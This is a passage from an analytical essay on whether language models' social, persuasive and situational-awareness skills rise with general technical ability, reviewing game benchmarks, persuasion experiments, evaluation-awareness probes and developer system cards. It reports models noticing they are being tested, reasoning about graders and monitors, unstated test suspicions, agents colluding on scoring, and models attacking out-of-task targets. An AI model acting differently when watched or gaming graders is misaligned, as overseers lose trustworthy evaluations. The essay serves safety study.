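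The overall rating has a rank correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro and 0.75 with GPQA. These correlations are strong, but weaker than the 0.99 between the two knowledge tests, which rank the ten models in almost the same order. The correlations also differ greatly between kinds of game. He and colleagues report them for hidden-role, matrix and economic games, and the other two in the table are calculated from their published ratings and scores.

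| Kind of game | Example | Competitive games | Rank correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances and voting | Survivor | 2 | 0.91 |
| Hidden roles | Werewolves | 6 | 0.81 |
| Matrix games | Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0.56 |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice | 4 | 0.24 |
| Economic games | Bargaining | 2 | −0.05 |

In the hidden-role games, some players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolves, the werewolves kill a villager each night, and each day the whole group talks and votes on whom to throw out. As villagers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three-quarters of their votes for werewolves, compared with about 40% for random voting and 16% for Qwen3-1.7B.

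When He and colleagues replayed Werewolves without the discussion, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games instead of 96%, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 725 Elo points to 232. Letting each model reason privately instead hardly helped. So strong and weak models differ in this game mostly in how they use what other players say. One would expect a model trained on text to improve at this as it gets better at everything else.

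The matrix games involve little or no talk. Each player repeatedly picks one of a few options, and a table gives the payoffs. The correlation is lower here partly because there isn't much skill to measure. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, no strategy reliably beats a player who moves at random. Across the matrix games, the median model rated only 10 points above a random player, compared with 205 in the hidden-role games. Two models did clearly worse than random.

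The economic result, which rests on two games, bargaining over tokens and trading cards, also looks more dramatic than it is. GPT-5-mini was well ahead of the other nine models, which were within 64 points of each other, so their order means little. To check whether noise could explain the odd rankings, He and colleagues split the games into random halves and compared the results. The economic ranking was less repeatable than most, but too repeatable to be only a noisy copy of the overall ranking. It is fair to conclude that knowledge doesn't predict which models haggle well, but only because most of these models haggle about equally well.

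The bluffing games produced the most surprising ranking. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o still came first and second, but Gemma3-4B came third, and Gemma3-27B, a model from the same family nearly seven times the size, came last. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, won Sheriff of Nottingham. In this game, merchants declare what is in their bags, sometimes offering a bribe, and the sheriff decides whether to look inside. Qwen3-1.7B almost never smuggled, and as sheriff it opened 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. This was good play because 85% of those bags held contraband. GPT-5-mini opened only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe, and kept the bribes. Each bribe was worth more to GPT-5-mini than a search would have been, but letting the bag through gained the smuggler even more, and the game ranks players by their gold.

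The small model did well by hardly bluffing, so its result doesn't show that it bluffs better. Qwen3-1.7B also finished first in Insider, a word-guessing game with one secretly informed player, because it asked such poor questions that the informed player usually had to name the word. Doing so revealed who that player was. Results like these show that a simple habit can suit a particular game, not that small models understand people better.

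He and colleagues also found that models' ability to keep secrets tracks theory of mind much more closely than knowledge. In Chameleon, players give clues to show that they know a secret word without revealing it to the Chameleon, the one player who doesn't. In Spyfall, they protect a shared location in a similar way. Secret-keeping in the two games correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, but only between 0.34 and 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Even the strong models leaked secrets in ways a thoughtful person wouldn't. GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue in Chameleon, but it named the word in 96% of the discussions that followed, usually while explaining why somebody's clue looked suspicious. The instructions didn't say that the Chameleon could read the discussion, but the rules made it clear that the Chameleon was taking part.

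These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. A measured correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.4 could be partly chance. The difference between 0.81 for hidden-role games and roughly zero for economic games is harder to explain by chance.

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, is the clearest sign in these data that technical and strategic competence can separate. It scores 52% on GPQA, the same as GPT-4o, and its MMLU-Pro score is the fourth best of the ten. But its rating in the hidden-role games is 917, compared with 1116 for GPT-4o and similar to models with much lower science scores. As a villager, it found werewolves no more often than chance. This is a single case, and Qwen3-4B does have some social skill (it scores 64% on ToMBench).

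### What human judges prefer

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, describing social intelligence as "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". In statistical terms, this means a correlation near zero.

Wang and colleagues compare 15 models with a method similar to Chatbot Arena's. Each model plays a character in a written scene. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is being cut, and Jamie has just said that he was answering emails at two in the morning. The model, playing Alex, first writes its inferences about what the characters are feeling and thinking, then replies in one to three sentences. At least three trained annotators compare the replies of two anonymous models and say which is better, or that both are good or both poor. The researchers collected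 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenes and used them to calculate Elo ratings.

The annotators agreed reasonably well. All three gave the same answer 39% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. The winning reply was the longer one in only 51% of cases, so the annotators weren't simply rewarding length.

The evidence for "orthogonal" is much thinner. Wang and colleagues don't give a correlation. They point to two pairs of models that do about equally well on science, coding and agent benchmarks but not in the arena, where Qwen3.5-397B falls well behind Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, falls well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

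Two such pairs would be easy to find even if the correlation were high. If it were 0.8, technical scores would account for 64% of the variation in social scores (0.8 squared) and leave 36% unexplained. Among models with identical technical scores, the standard deviation of social scores would be 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) times that of the whole group. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of $0.6 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.85, times the group's. So about one technically matched pair in four would differ in social skill by more than a full standard deviation of the group. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and somebody looking for mismatches would find several.

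The rest of the ranking doesn't look independent of general ability either. The top three were GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, all large commercial models. The smaller models, including Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Olmo 3.1 32B Think, came last, even though Olmo was trained to reason step by step. If social skill were unrelated to general ability, at least some small models should have landed in the upper half.

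The arena gives better evidence for a weaker claim, that social ability isn't a single skill. Rankings differed between scenes about friendship, family, romance and strangers, and each ranking was fairly stable when the researchers split its data in half. Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments were about what the character did, and nearly all of them drew more criticism than praise. Annotators typically complained that a model had read the situation adequately but failed to repair the relationship or settle the problem. This gap between understanding and acting also appeared in Chameleon, where models that could hide a word in a clue gave it away in conversation.

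Wang and colleagues also asked four recent models to do the annotators' job. On 152 comparisons, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched the experts' choice between 43% and 45% of the time. A human annotator matched it 84% of the time, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. These models have excellent science and coding scores, but their judgment of what to say to a troubled friend was still far from that of the human readers. Preferring certain replies is different from being able to influence people, though, and a persuasive manipulator might score badly in this arena.

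### Five strong models against 14 people

Neither study compares its models with people playing the same part. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using 137 questions developed with panels of experts, mostly for Chinese social settings. Each question describes a situation and gives three possible responses, which the model has to rank from best to worst, and an answer counts only if the whole order is correct.

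Five leading models from early 2026 averaged 75%, and 14 educated Chinese adults averaged 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 led with 79% each. The significance test for the main comparison counts three runs of each of the five models as 15 separate models, which makes the models' advantage look more certain than it is. Still, models like these are clearly not socially incompetent on written tests. They did especially well on questions about responsibility to others and about using emotional information.

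The models did worst on communication, the only one of 11 areas where people reliably outscored them, by 52% to 43%. One question asks how to behave at a first meeting, and one of the options is to bow at 180 degrees, which would mean folding the body in half. Most people (71%) ranked that option last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 consistently ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 described the bow as a sign of politeness.

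Qi and colleagues have too little data to support their inference that communication is a relatively independent skill which ordinary scaling may not improve. Their evidence is that the two best models overall were the two worst at communication, while Claude Opus 4.7, last overall, was the best at it. However, there were only 12 communication questions, and the gap between the worst score (36%) and the best (50%) is less than two questions. Claude got every question about multi-turn conversation right and Qwen3.6-Plus got every one wrong, but such sub-areas have only about two questions each.

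NICE has no technical section, so it can't show directly whether social and technical scores go together. It does show that the social differences between leading models are small, with all five scoring within eight percentage points of each other overall.

### Why a narrow group of models hides the link

SocialGym and SocialArena can both be right, because they mostly cover different ranges of technical skill. SocialGym's models range from one with 1.7 billion parameters, which scores 41% on MMLU-Pro, to GPT-5-mini, which scores 83%. SocialArena describes its 15 entrants as frontier models, and most are much closer together in technical skill. Qwen3-32B appears in both, ranking fifth out of ten in SocialGym and among the last few in SocialArena.

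Statisticians call the effect of such a choice "range restriction." Among adults in general, taller people tend to be better at basketball. Among professional players, who are nearly all tall, height explains much less of the difference in success, although it helps just as much.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Take the earlier case, in which technical and social scores correlate at 0.8 across a broad group of models and both have a variance of 1. Technical skill accounts for 0.64 of the social variance, and everything else for 0.36. Now keep only models from a narrow band, in which the standard deviation of technical scores is 30% of what it was. The technical part of the social variance shrinks by 0.3 squared, from 0.64 to 0.058. The other part stays at 0.36, because nothing about choosing similar technical scores makes the models alike in other ways. The new correlation is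 the square root of the technical share:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.058}{0.058 + 0.36}} \approx 0.37.$$

In general, if the original correlation is $r$ and the spread shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its old size, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

An extra point of technical skill still brings the same average gain in social skill, but technical skill now varies less, so it accounts for less of the variation in social skill. The formula assumes that the relationship is the same straight line at every level of technical skill, which nobody has checked for the newest models.

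SocialGym allows a rough test of the range-restriction formula. Across its ten models, MMLU-Pro scores and the overall game rating have a correlation of 0.79. Removing the best model on MMLU-Pro and the three worst leaves six models with 38% of the original spread in MMLU-Pro scores. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.44 for these six, and the actual figure is about 0.3. Six models are too few to distinguish those two values, but the correlation fell by roughly the predicted amount.

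So range restriction is probably enough to explain why Wang and colleagues found that leading models had similar technical skill but different social skill. Their own explanation, that training focused on technical tasks has stopped improving social skill in the top models, could still be right. Testing the two explanations would take a study that measures both skills in several dozen recent models, including enough weak ones to show how the skills are related across the full range.

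How the two competences relate across a wide range of models matters more than how they relate within a narrow range when judging whether a dangerous system would have both. If the third-best and fifth-best models are both good with people, it matters little which is better. A model near the top technically and near the bottom socially would matter, but the closest general-purpose example in these studies is Qwen3-4B, which isn't near the top on any measure.

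### Persuasion

Persuasion is the social skill that worries people most, because a system that needs human help has to persuade people to give it. In SocialGym's five games that call for persuasion, such as Survivor, models' ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.76 with their MMLU-Pro scores. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive player. After it first called for a vote against a player, 74% of the other players' votes went to that player, compared with about 24% expected by chance. But the players it persuaded were other language models, most of them weaker.

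Experiments on people find a weaker effect of size. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 720 messages changed the views of 25,982 people. The messages covered ten American political issues and were written by 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and this advantage was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Small models were less persuasive mainly because they wrote less competent messages, and once a model writes competently, making it bigger adds little.

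Unlike a single written message, a conversation lets a model answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models converse with nearly 77,000 people across three experiments. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring the argument to the individual. The most persuasive methods worked by filling conversations with factual claims, but they also made more of those claims false.

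These results fit the idea that the general ability that comes with scale makes a model ordinarily competent at persuasion, and deliberate training makes it better. If so, exceptional persuasiveness would depend more on whether the developer, or someone else with access to the model, trained it to persuade than on how good the model was at science.

AI systems were already highly persuasive by June 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because the study compared AI with people, it can't show how much of this skill came from general ability and how much from training or instructions. But it makes it hard to argue that today's technically strong systems are held back by an inability to persuade people in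 conversation.

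## Does a model's knowledge of its own situation grow with its general ability?

Besides theory of mind and persuasion, a system trying to hide from its operators would need situational awareness, including the ability to tell whether it is being tested. The newest commercial models are better than their predecessors at distinguishing tests from real use. It is less clear whether this ability grows with model size, because two studies of open models reached opposite conclusions.

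Situational awareness overlaps with technical competence, because a good knowledge of machine learning includes a lot about language models. A model still has to apply that knowledge to itself.

### How to measure it

The simplest way to measure this knowledge is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript. Some questions were direct, and others were indirect, such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

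Researchers summarise such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. For example, if three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and a value of 0 means that every test transcript scored lower than every real one.

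Li and colleagues chose AUROC because asking about tests can make a model suspect one. If the question raises every score equally, the transcripts stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But AUROC doesn't correct for a question that raises some scores more than others, or for a model that recognises a test and lies about it. Li and colleagues say nobody has checked whether models answer these questions honestly.

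Berglund and colleagues used another method. They trained a model on certain facts and then tested whether it used them in its later behaviour.

A third method is to build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. At each layer, they average the lists for each kind of text and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction. The further a new text's numbers lie in that direction, the higher its score. Researchers calculate an AUROC for every layer and usually report the best one. Choosing the layer after seeing the results inflates every model's result a little, especially for models with many layers. Probes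 also require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on open models, whose developers publish the parameters.

### Acting on facts from training

In the fictitious-chatbot tests by Berglund and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, behaved like the right chatbot 17% of the time after training on paraphrased descriptions of the chatbots, compared with 2% without that training. Scores rose with size in both GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 models. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, so larger models were better at acting on them. Part of the improvement came from general skill at the tasks, since smaller models also did worse when the prompt spelled the tasks out.

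Models did much worse when they had to combine facts. In one version, they were trained on some documents saying that a company called Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin, and on others saying that Pangolin answers in German. Responding correctly as Latent AI's assistant required both facts, and the best model scored only 9%.

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether such reading changes what a model learns later. They trained a small LLaMA model to write film reviews, giving it up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 more for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model that had read everything except the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the bonus.

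A model that has read how developers score models like it could find unintended ways to score well. The experiments were artificial, though, and used models that are now very old.

### Conflicting results on size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on open models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They reported testing 15 models and finding that evaluation awareness follows a power law,

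$$A = cN^k,$$

where $A$ is awareness, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ were 0.2, for example, a model ten times as large would have about 1.6 times as much awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that one can use this law to forecast the awareness of future models. But they measured awareness as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, which can never exceed 0.5, so the law would have to break down at some size.

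In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found no such law within model families. Both studies used probes built from 203 pairs of artificial prompts and tested on the same 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions about what models know about themselves. Manek also asked the models directly whether each text came from a test.

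| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Position of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
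| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

With 200 texts of each kind, the standard error of these AUROCs is about 0.025. Gemma 2's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is much too large to be chance. In Qwen 2.5, the drop between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters is probably real, but the rise that follows could be chance.

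The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because it showed unusual patterns, which they attributed to the models having seen some benchmarks in training. They report in an appendix that awareness in Qwen didn't rise with size. Excluding a family partly because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more regular than it is. Qwen 2.5 is also the only family that both studies tested, and neither found a steady rise in it.

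Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models besides Qwen's, so their count of 15 may include the Qwen models they excluded. Five of the ten belong to Google's Gemma 3 family, and no other family has more than two. The researchers describe the largest Gemma 3 model as an outlier within its family. With so few sizes per family, most of the trend must come from comparing different families, which also differ in training data and methods.

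Their reason for excluding Qwen was also weak, since the evidence that it had seen benchmarks came from mathematics tests. Manek checked the awareness test itself by giving each model the first 60% of a question and comparing its continuation with the real ending. No model family had memorised the questions, and Qwen reproduced the endings about as badly as the others. The test's wording was also less predictable to the models than that of similar questions. The models may still have learned a lot from general discussion of AI tests online, which neither check would reveal.

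The two studies also measured probe performance slightly differently. Manek reports the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. Under their measure, a probe that sorts texts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, scores as well as one with an AUROC of 0.8.

A more basic problem is that a probe can find a difference between two sets of texts without the model knowing anything about its situation. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one of the smallest models, has the highest probe score in the table. When Manek asked it directly, it did no better than chance, and only 60% of its answers were usable. This model seems unlikely to understand its situation better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

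The position of the best layer supports the same conclusion. In the two largest Qwen models, it is at the very start of the network, where the model has done little more than register which words are present. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the idea of a test more abstractly, which would make it available earlier, but the model has done hardly any processing by then that could produce an abstract idea. I think the probe is more likely picking up words that are common in tests and rare in real requests, though Manek is right that finding out would take experiments on the models' internals.

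On direct questions, the three largest Qwen models all beat the three smallest, which is weak evidence of growth with size. But larger Gemma 2 models did worse by this measure too, and none of Manek's models has more than 32 billion parameters. These studies therefore don't show whether situational awareness grows with size in the models that matter most.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and watch its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), this modestly increased some misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. The model's behaviour therefore depended on this activity to some extent.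 Anthropic's alternative explanation for the increase is that considering whether a request is a test may simply help the model recognise misuse.

### Asking the leading models

Li and colleagues put their questions to 12 models, eight of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company's models improved with every release.

| Company | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
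| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

If release order were unrelated to the score, all three rows would be in rising order one time in 72. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

General ability could explain the trend, because each company's newest model in the study is also very capable. But newer models may also have been trained on more text about AI tests, including published examples. Anthropic's lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a small one, so the company's models differ in both size and release date. The study can't separate these influences.

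The scores also depend on which model produced the transcripts. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts that the same six had produced. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The model that generated a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, which is enough to change how the models rank. Li and colleagues developed a correction, but the figures in the table are uncorrected. The choice of questions matters too, because a set that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

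Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to spot a test when asked as an upper limit on its ability to spot one unprompted, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed without prompting. Whether a model thinks about tests unprompted depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, which can change while the ability stays the same.

### When technical training brings it out

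The most relevant evidence on whether situational awareness arises without anyone aiming for it comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. This part was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. They first reported their findings in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), and Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined them further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

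Apollo's alignment tests put the model in situations where it could misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log or deliberately failing an exam. Early in training, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of cases. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no such situations. The rate stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, so the model wasn't labeling every test an alignment test.

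Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Metagaming rose on engineering tests too. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise, because metagaming also rose in a situation where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score on an exam would stop OpenAI from deploying it, and its reasoning about the test increased over training. When they reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, that reasoning didn't increase significantly. The model seems to have learned to think about the test when doing so could affect its choice.

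Nobody tried to produce a model that notices alignment tests, so the emergence of such a model is good evidence that training for capability can unintentionally produce a strategic habit. A plausible reason is that working out what the grader wants helps a model earn rewards on almost any task. In a related case reported by METR in August 2026, AI agents given a technical task reasoned about how it was scored and worked together.

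But the same training didn't significantly improve o3's ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The model probably had the knowledge already, perhaps from pretraining, and the training made it more likely to use it. Li and colleagues cite a larger change in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned evaluation in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Results like these are therefore better evidence of what triggers situational awareness than of how much of it a model has.

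### What developers reported in 2026

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, with another model imitating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. Astra's suspicions in the replays were correct, since the tools were imitations.

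In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of reasoning effort, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned.

A more capable model doesn't always speculate more about contacting other AI agents. On very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about this in 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled, while Astra did so in under 4%.

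The pattern among Claude models is irregular too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned evaluation less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more than earlier models, though it was less capable than recent Opus and Mythos models. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, but an automated auditing tool gave the opposite result, which Anthropic thought was wrong.

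Counting how often models mention being tested also misses much of their awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 7.6% of turns in the model's test conversations showed clear signs that it suspected a test, either in its writing or in its internal activity, but it stated the suspicion in only 1.1%. Anthropic likewise said that the later Mythos 5's awareness was significant and not always stated. OpenAI reported that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so a fall in mentions may not mean a fall in awareness.

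Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested when they aren't. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their task. A model that often suspects a test may therefore be wrong about its situation, and could do real damage because it believes its actions have no consequences.

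## Does the pattern show one underlying ability or one common way of building models?

Skills can rise together across models because one ability drives them all, or because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent" in its post on Claudiness. In the deep reading, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which improves it at everything. In the contingent reading, each skill takes separate work that doesn't improve the others, and models have many skills only because customers want them and developers pay for each one.

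Some AI systems have had one narrow ability, and others have had many. AlphaGo became better at Go than any person but could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict the next word of web text beat specialised programs at one language task after another, without being trained for each one.

Epoch's writer leans slightly towards the view that the pattern comes from a common way of building models. Claude is strong at agentic coding but not exceptional at mathematics, which is weak evidence for this view. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That may be stronger evidence, since much of this spending would be unnecessary if models had a single underlying ability. But Epoch concedes that training in such environments might also improve a model's other skills.

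Both explanations predict that models will keep improving in all areas while developers can afford to work on everything. Their predictions differ for a model trained heavily in chemistry and taught little about people. If there is one underlying ability, that model would become good with people anyway.

### Why the scores look the same

Suppose that every AI company has a chemistry team and a negotiation team, which never share any work. Each company gives both teams the same budget, $B$, and each team's results depend on its budget and on luck:

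$$\text{chemistry} = B + E_1, \qquad \text{negotiation} = B + E_2.$$

The budget has a variance of 4 across companies. The luck terms $E_1$ and $E_2$ each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to the budget. Each skill then has a variance of 5. The two skills vary together only through the budget, so their covariance is 4, and their correlation is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{5}} = 0.8.$$

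Judging by the scores alone, good chemists tend to be good negotiators, although neither skill helps the other. Among companies with the same budget, only luck varies, and the correlation between the two scores is 0. Statisticians call the budget a common cause, or confounder.

Now let $B$ stand for a single general ability with a variance of 4, and let the two luck terms be errors in the chemistry and negotiation tests. The equations don't change, so the correlation is still 0.8. With any number of tests, the two explanations produce the same correlations, first component and variance explained, so the single factor Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models fits either explanation.

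Comparing models with equal budgets helps only a little. If their strategic and technical scores were uncorrelated, that would count against one underlying ability, because companies presumably differ in how well they turn money into ability, and that difference should affect both scores. A positive correlation would not distinguish between the two explanations, since a company with unusually good engineers might do well at both skills for that reason.

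### What real models have in common

Computing power is the best-documented common cause. Within a family of models, the first component that Ruan and colleagues found and their separate components for reasoning and programming all generally tracked computing power. So even if general ability, reasoning and programming are distinct, a bigger training run can change all of them at once. Kearns's work supports the same point, since his dominant factor disappeared once he allowed for model size.

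Krakauer lists other ways a set of language models differs from the random sample of people that psychologists would want. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give the models the same strengths. Developers also design each model to improve on earlier ones, so release date affects every score. They train with popular benchmarks in mind, too. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for example, included a table of results on 19 benchmarks. A company that wants to lead on every benchmark will produce correlated scores even if each benchmark takes separate work.

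Developers also copy from each other's models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama on text from R1, DeepSeek's own reasoning model. A distilled model tends to pick up several of the original's skills together, so finding those skills together doesn't show whether they depend on each other.

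### Removing the time trend

Release date is the easiest of these causes to control for, because it is public. In the two-team example, budgets differ more over a longer time span. If the variance in budgets rose from 4 to 9, the correlation would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the teams still shared no work. This is why Epoch AI warns about benchmarks that cover a wide range of dates.

Release date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores on Krakauer's five benchmarks. When he corrected for it, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.47 (GSM8K with GPQA) to 0.90 (GSM8K with HumanEval), and parallel analysis again kept only the first component.

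So newer models being better at everything can't be the whole explanation. But correcting for release date doesn't remove other common causes. On Krakauer's general scale, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scores 0. Release date can't explain this gap, and correcting for it makes the gap wider. OpenAI probably put far more resources into GPT-4, which would have raised its scores on all five benchmarks.

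The correction could also remove too much. If there is one general ability and it has improved steadily since 2023, subtracting the trend subtracts part of that ability. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of how much a shared ability explains.

Krakauer also tried to test directly whether the general factor comes from something inside the models. He reasoned that if it does, the correlations left between benchmarks after removing the factor should look the same in different periods. He compared two periods using four benchmarks, and the correlation had the same sign in both periods for four of the six pairs. He concluded that the broad split between reasoning and routine execution is real.

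This is weak support, because those four pairs were all negative, and removing the first component would make most pairs negative in both periods anyway. The strongest positive link, between MATH and GPQA in a version with five benchmarks, fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Even a stable pattern might only mean that developers kept the same priorities.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have debated a similar question about human intelligence for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without one. If the mind has thousands of small, unrelated elements and each test uses a random 80% of them, any two tests will share about 64% of all the elements. That is 80% of what each test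 uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.8.

Mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, adds another possibility. In this theory, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Adults would then show a strong general factor even though no general ability existed at the start.

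Thomson's account is the most useful because it falls between Epoch's two readings. Following a long text, obeying an instruction and remembering who did what help in both a chemistry exam and a negotiation. Training a model on chemistry would then improve its negotiating somewhat, but only through the elements the two skills share.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, apply a similar distinction to AI. They define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks, and realism as the further claim that some hidden property produces that performance. They argue that one can accept generality without accepting realism. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains for good average performance across all three sports and succeeds without assuming that any "athletic intelligence"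 exists. The researchers stipulate that no such quality could fit all three sports, so the example shows only that we don't have to assume a hidden ability, not that none exists.

### Looking inside the networks

Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can damage one part of a model and measure which abilities get worse, as often as they like. If social and technical skill were a single ability, damage that weakens one should also weaken the other.

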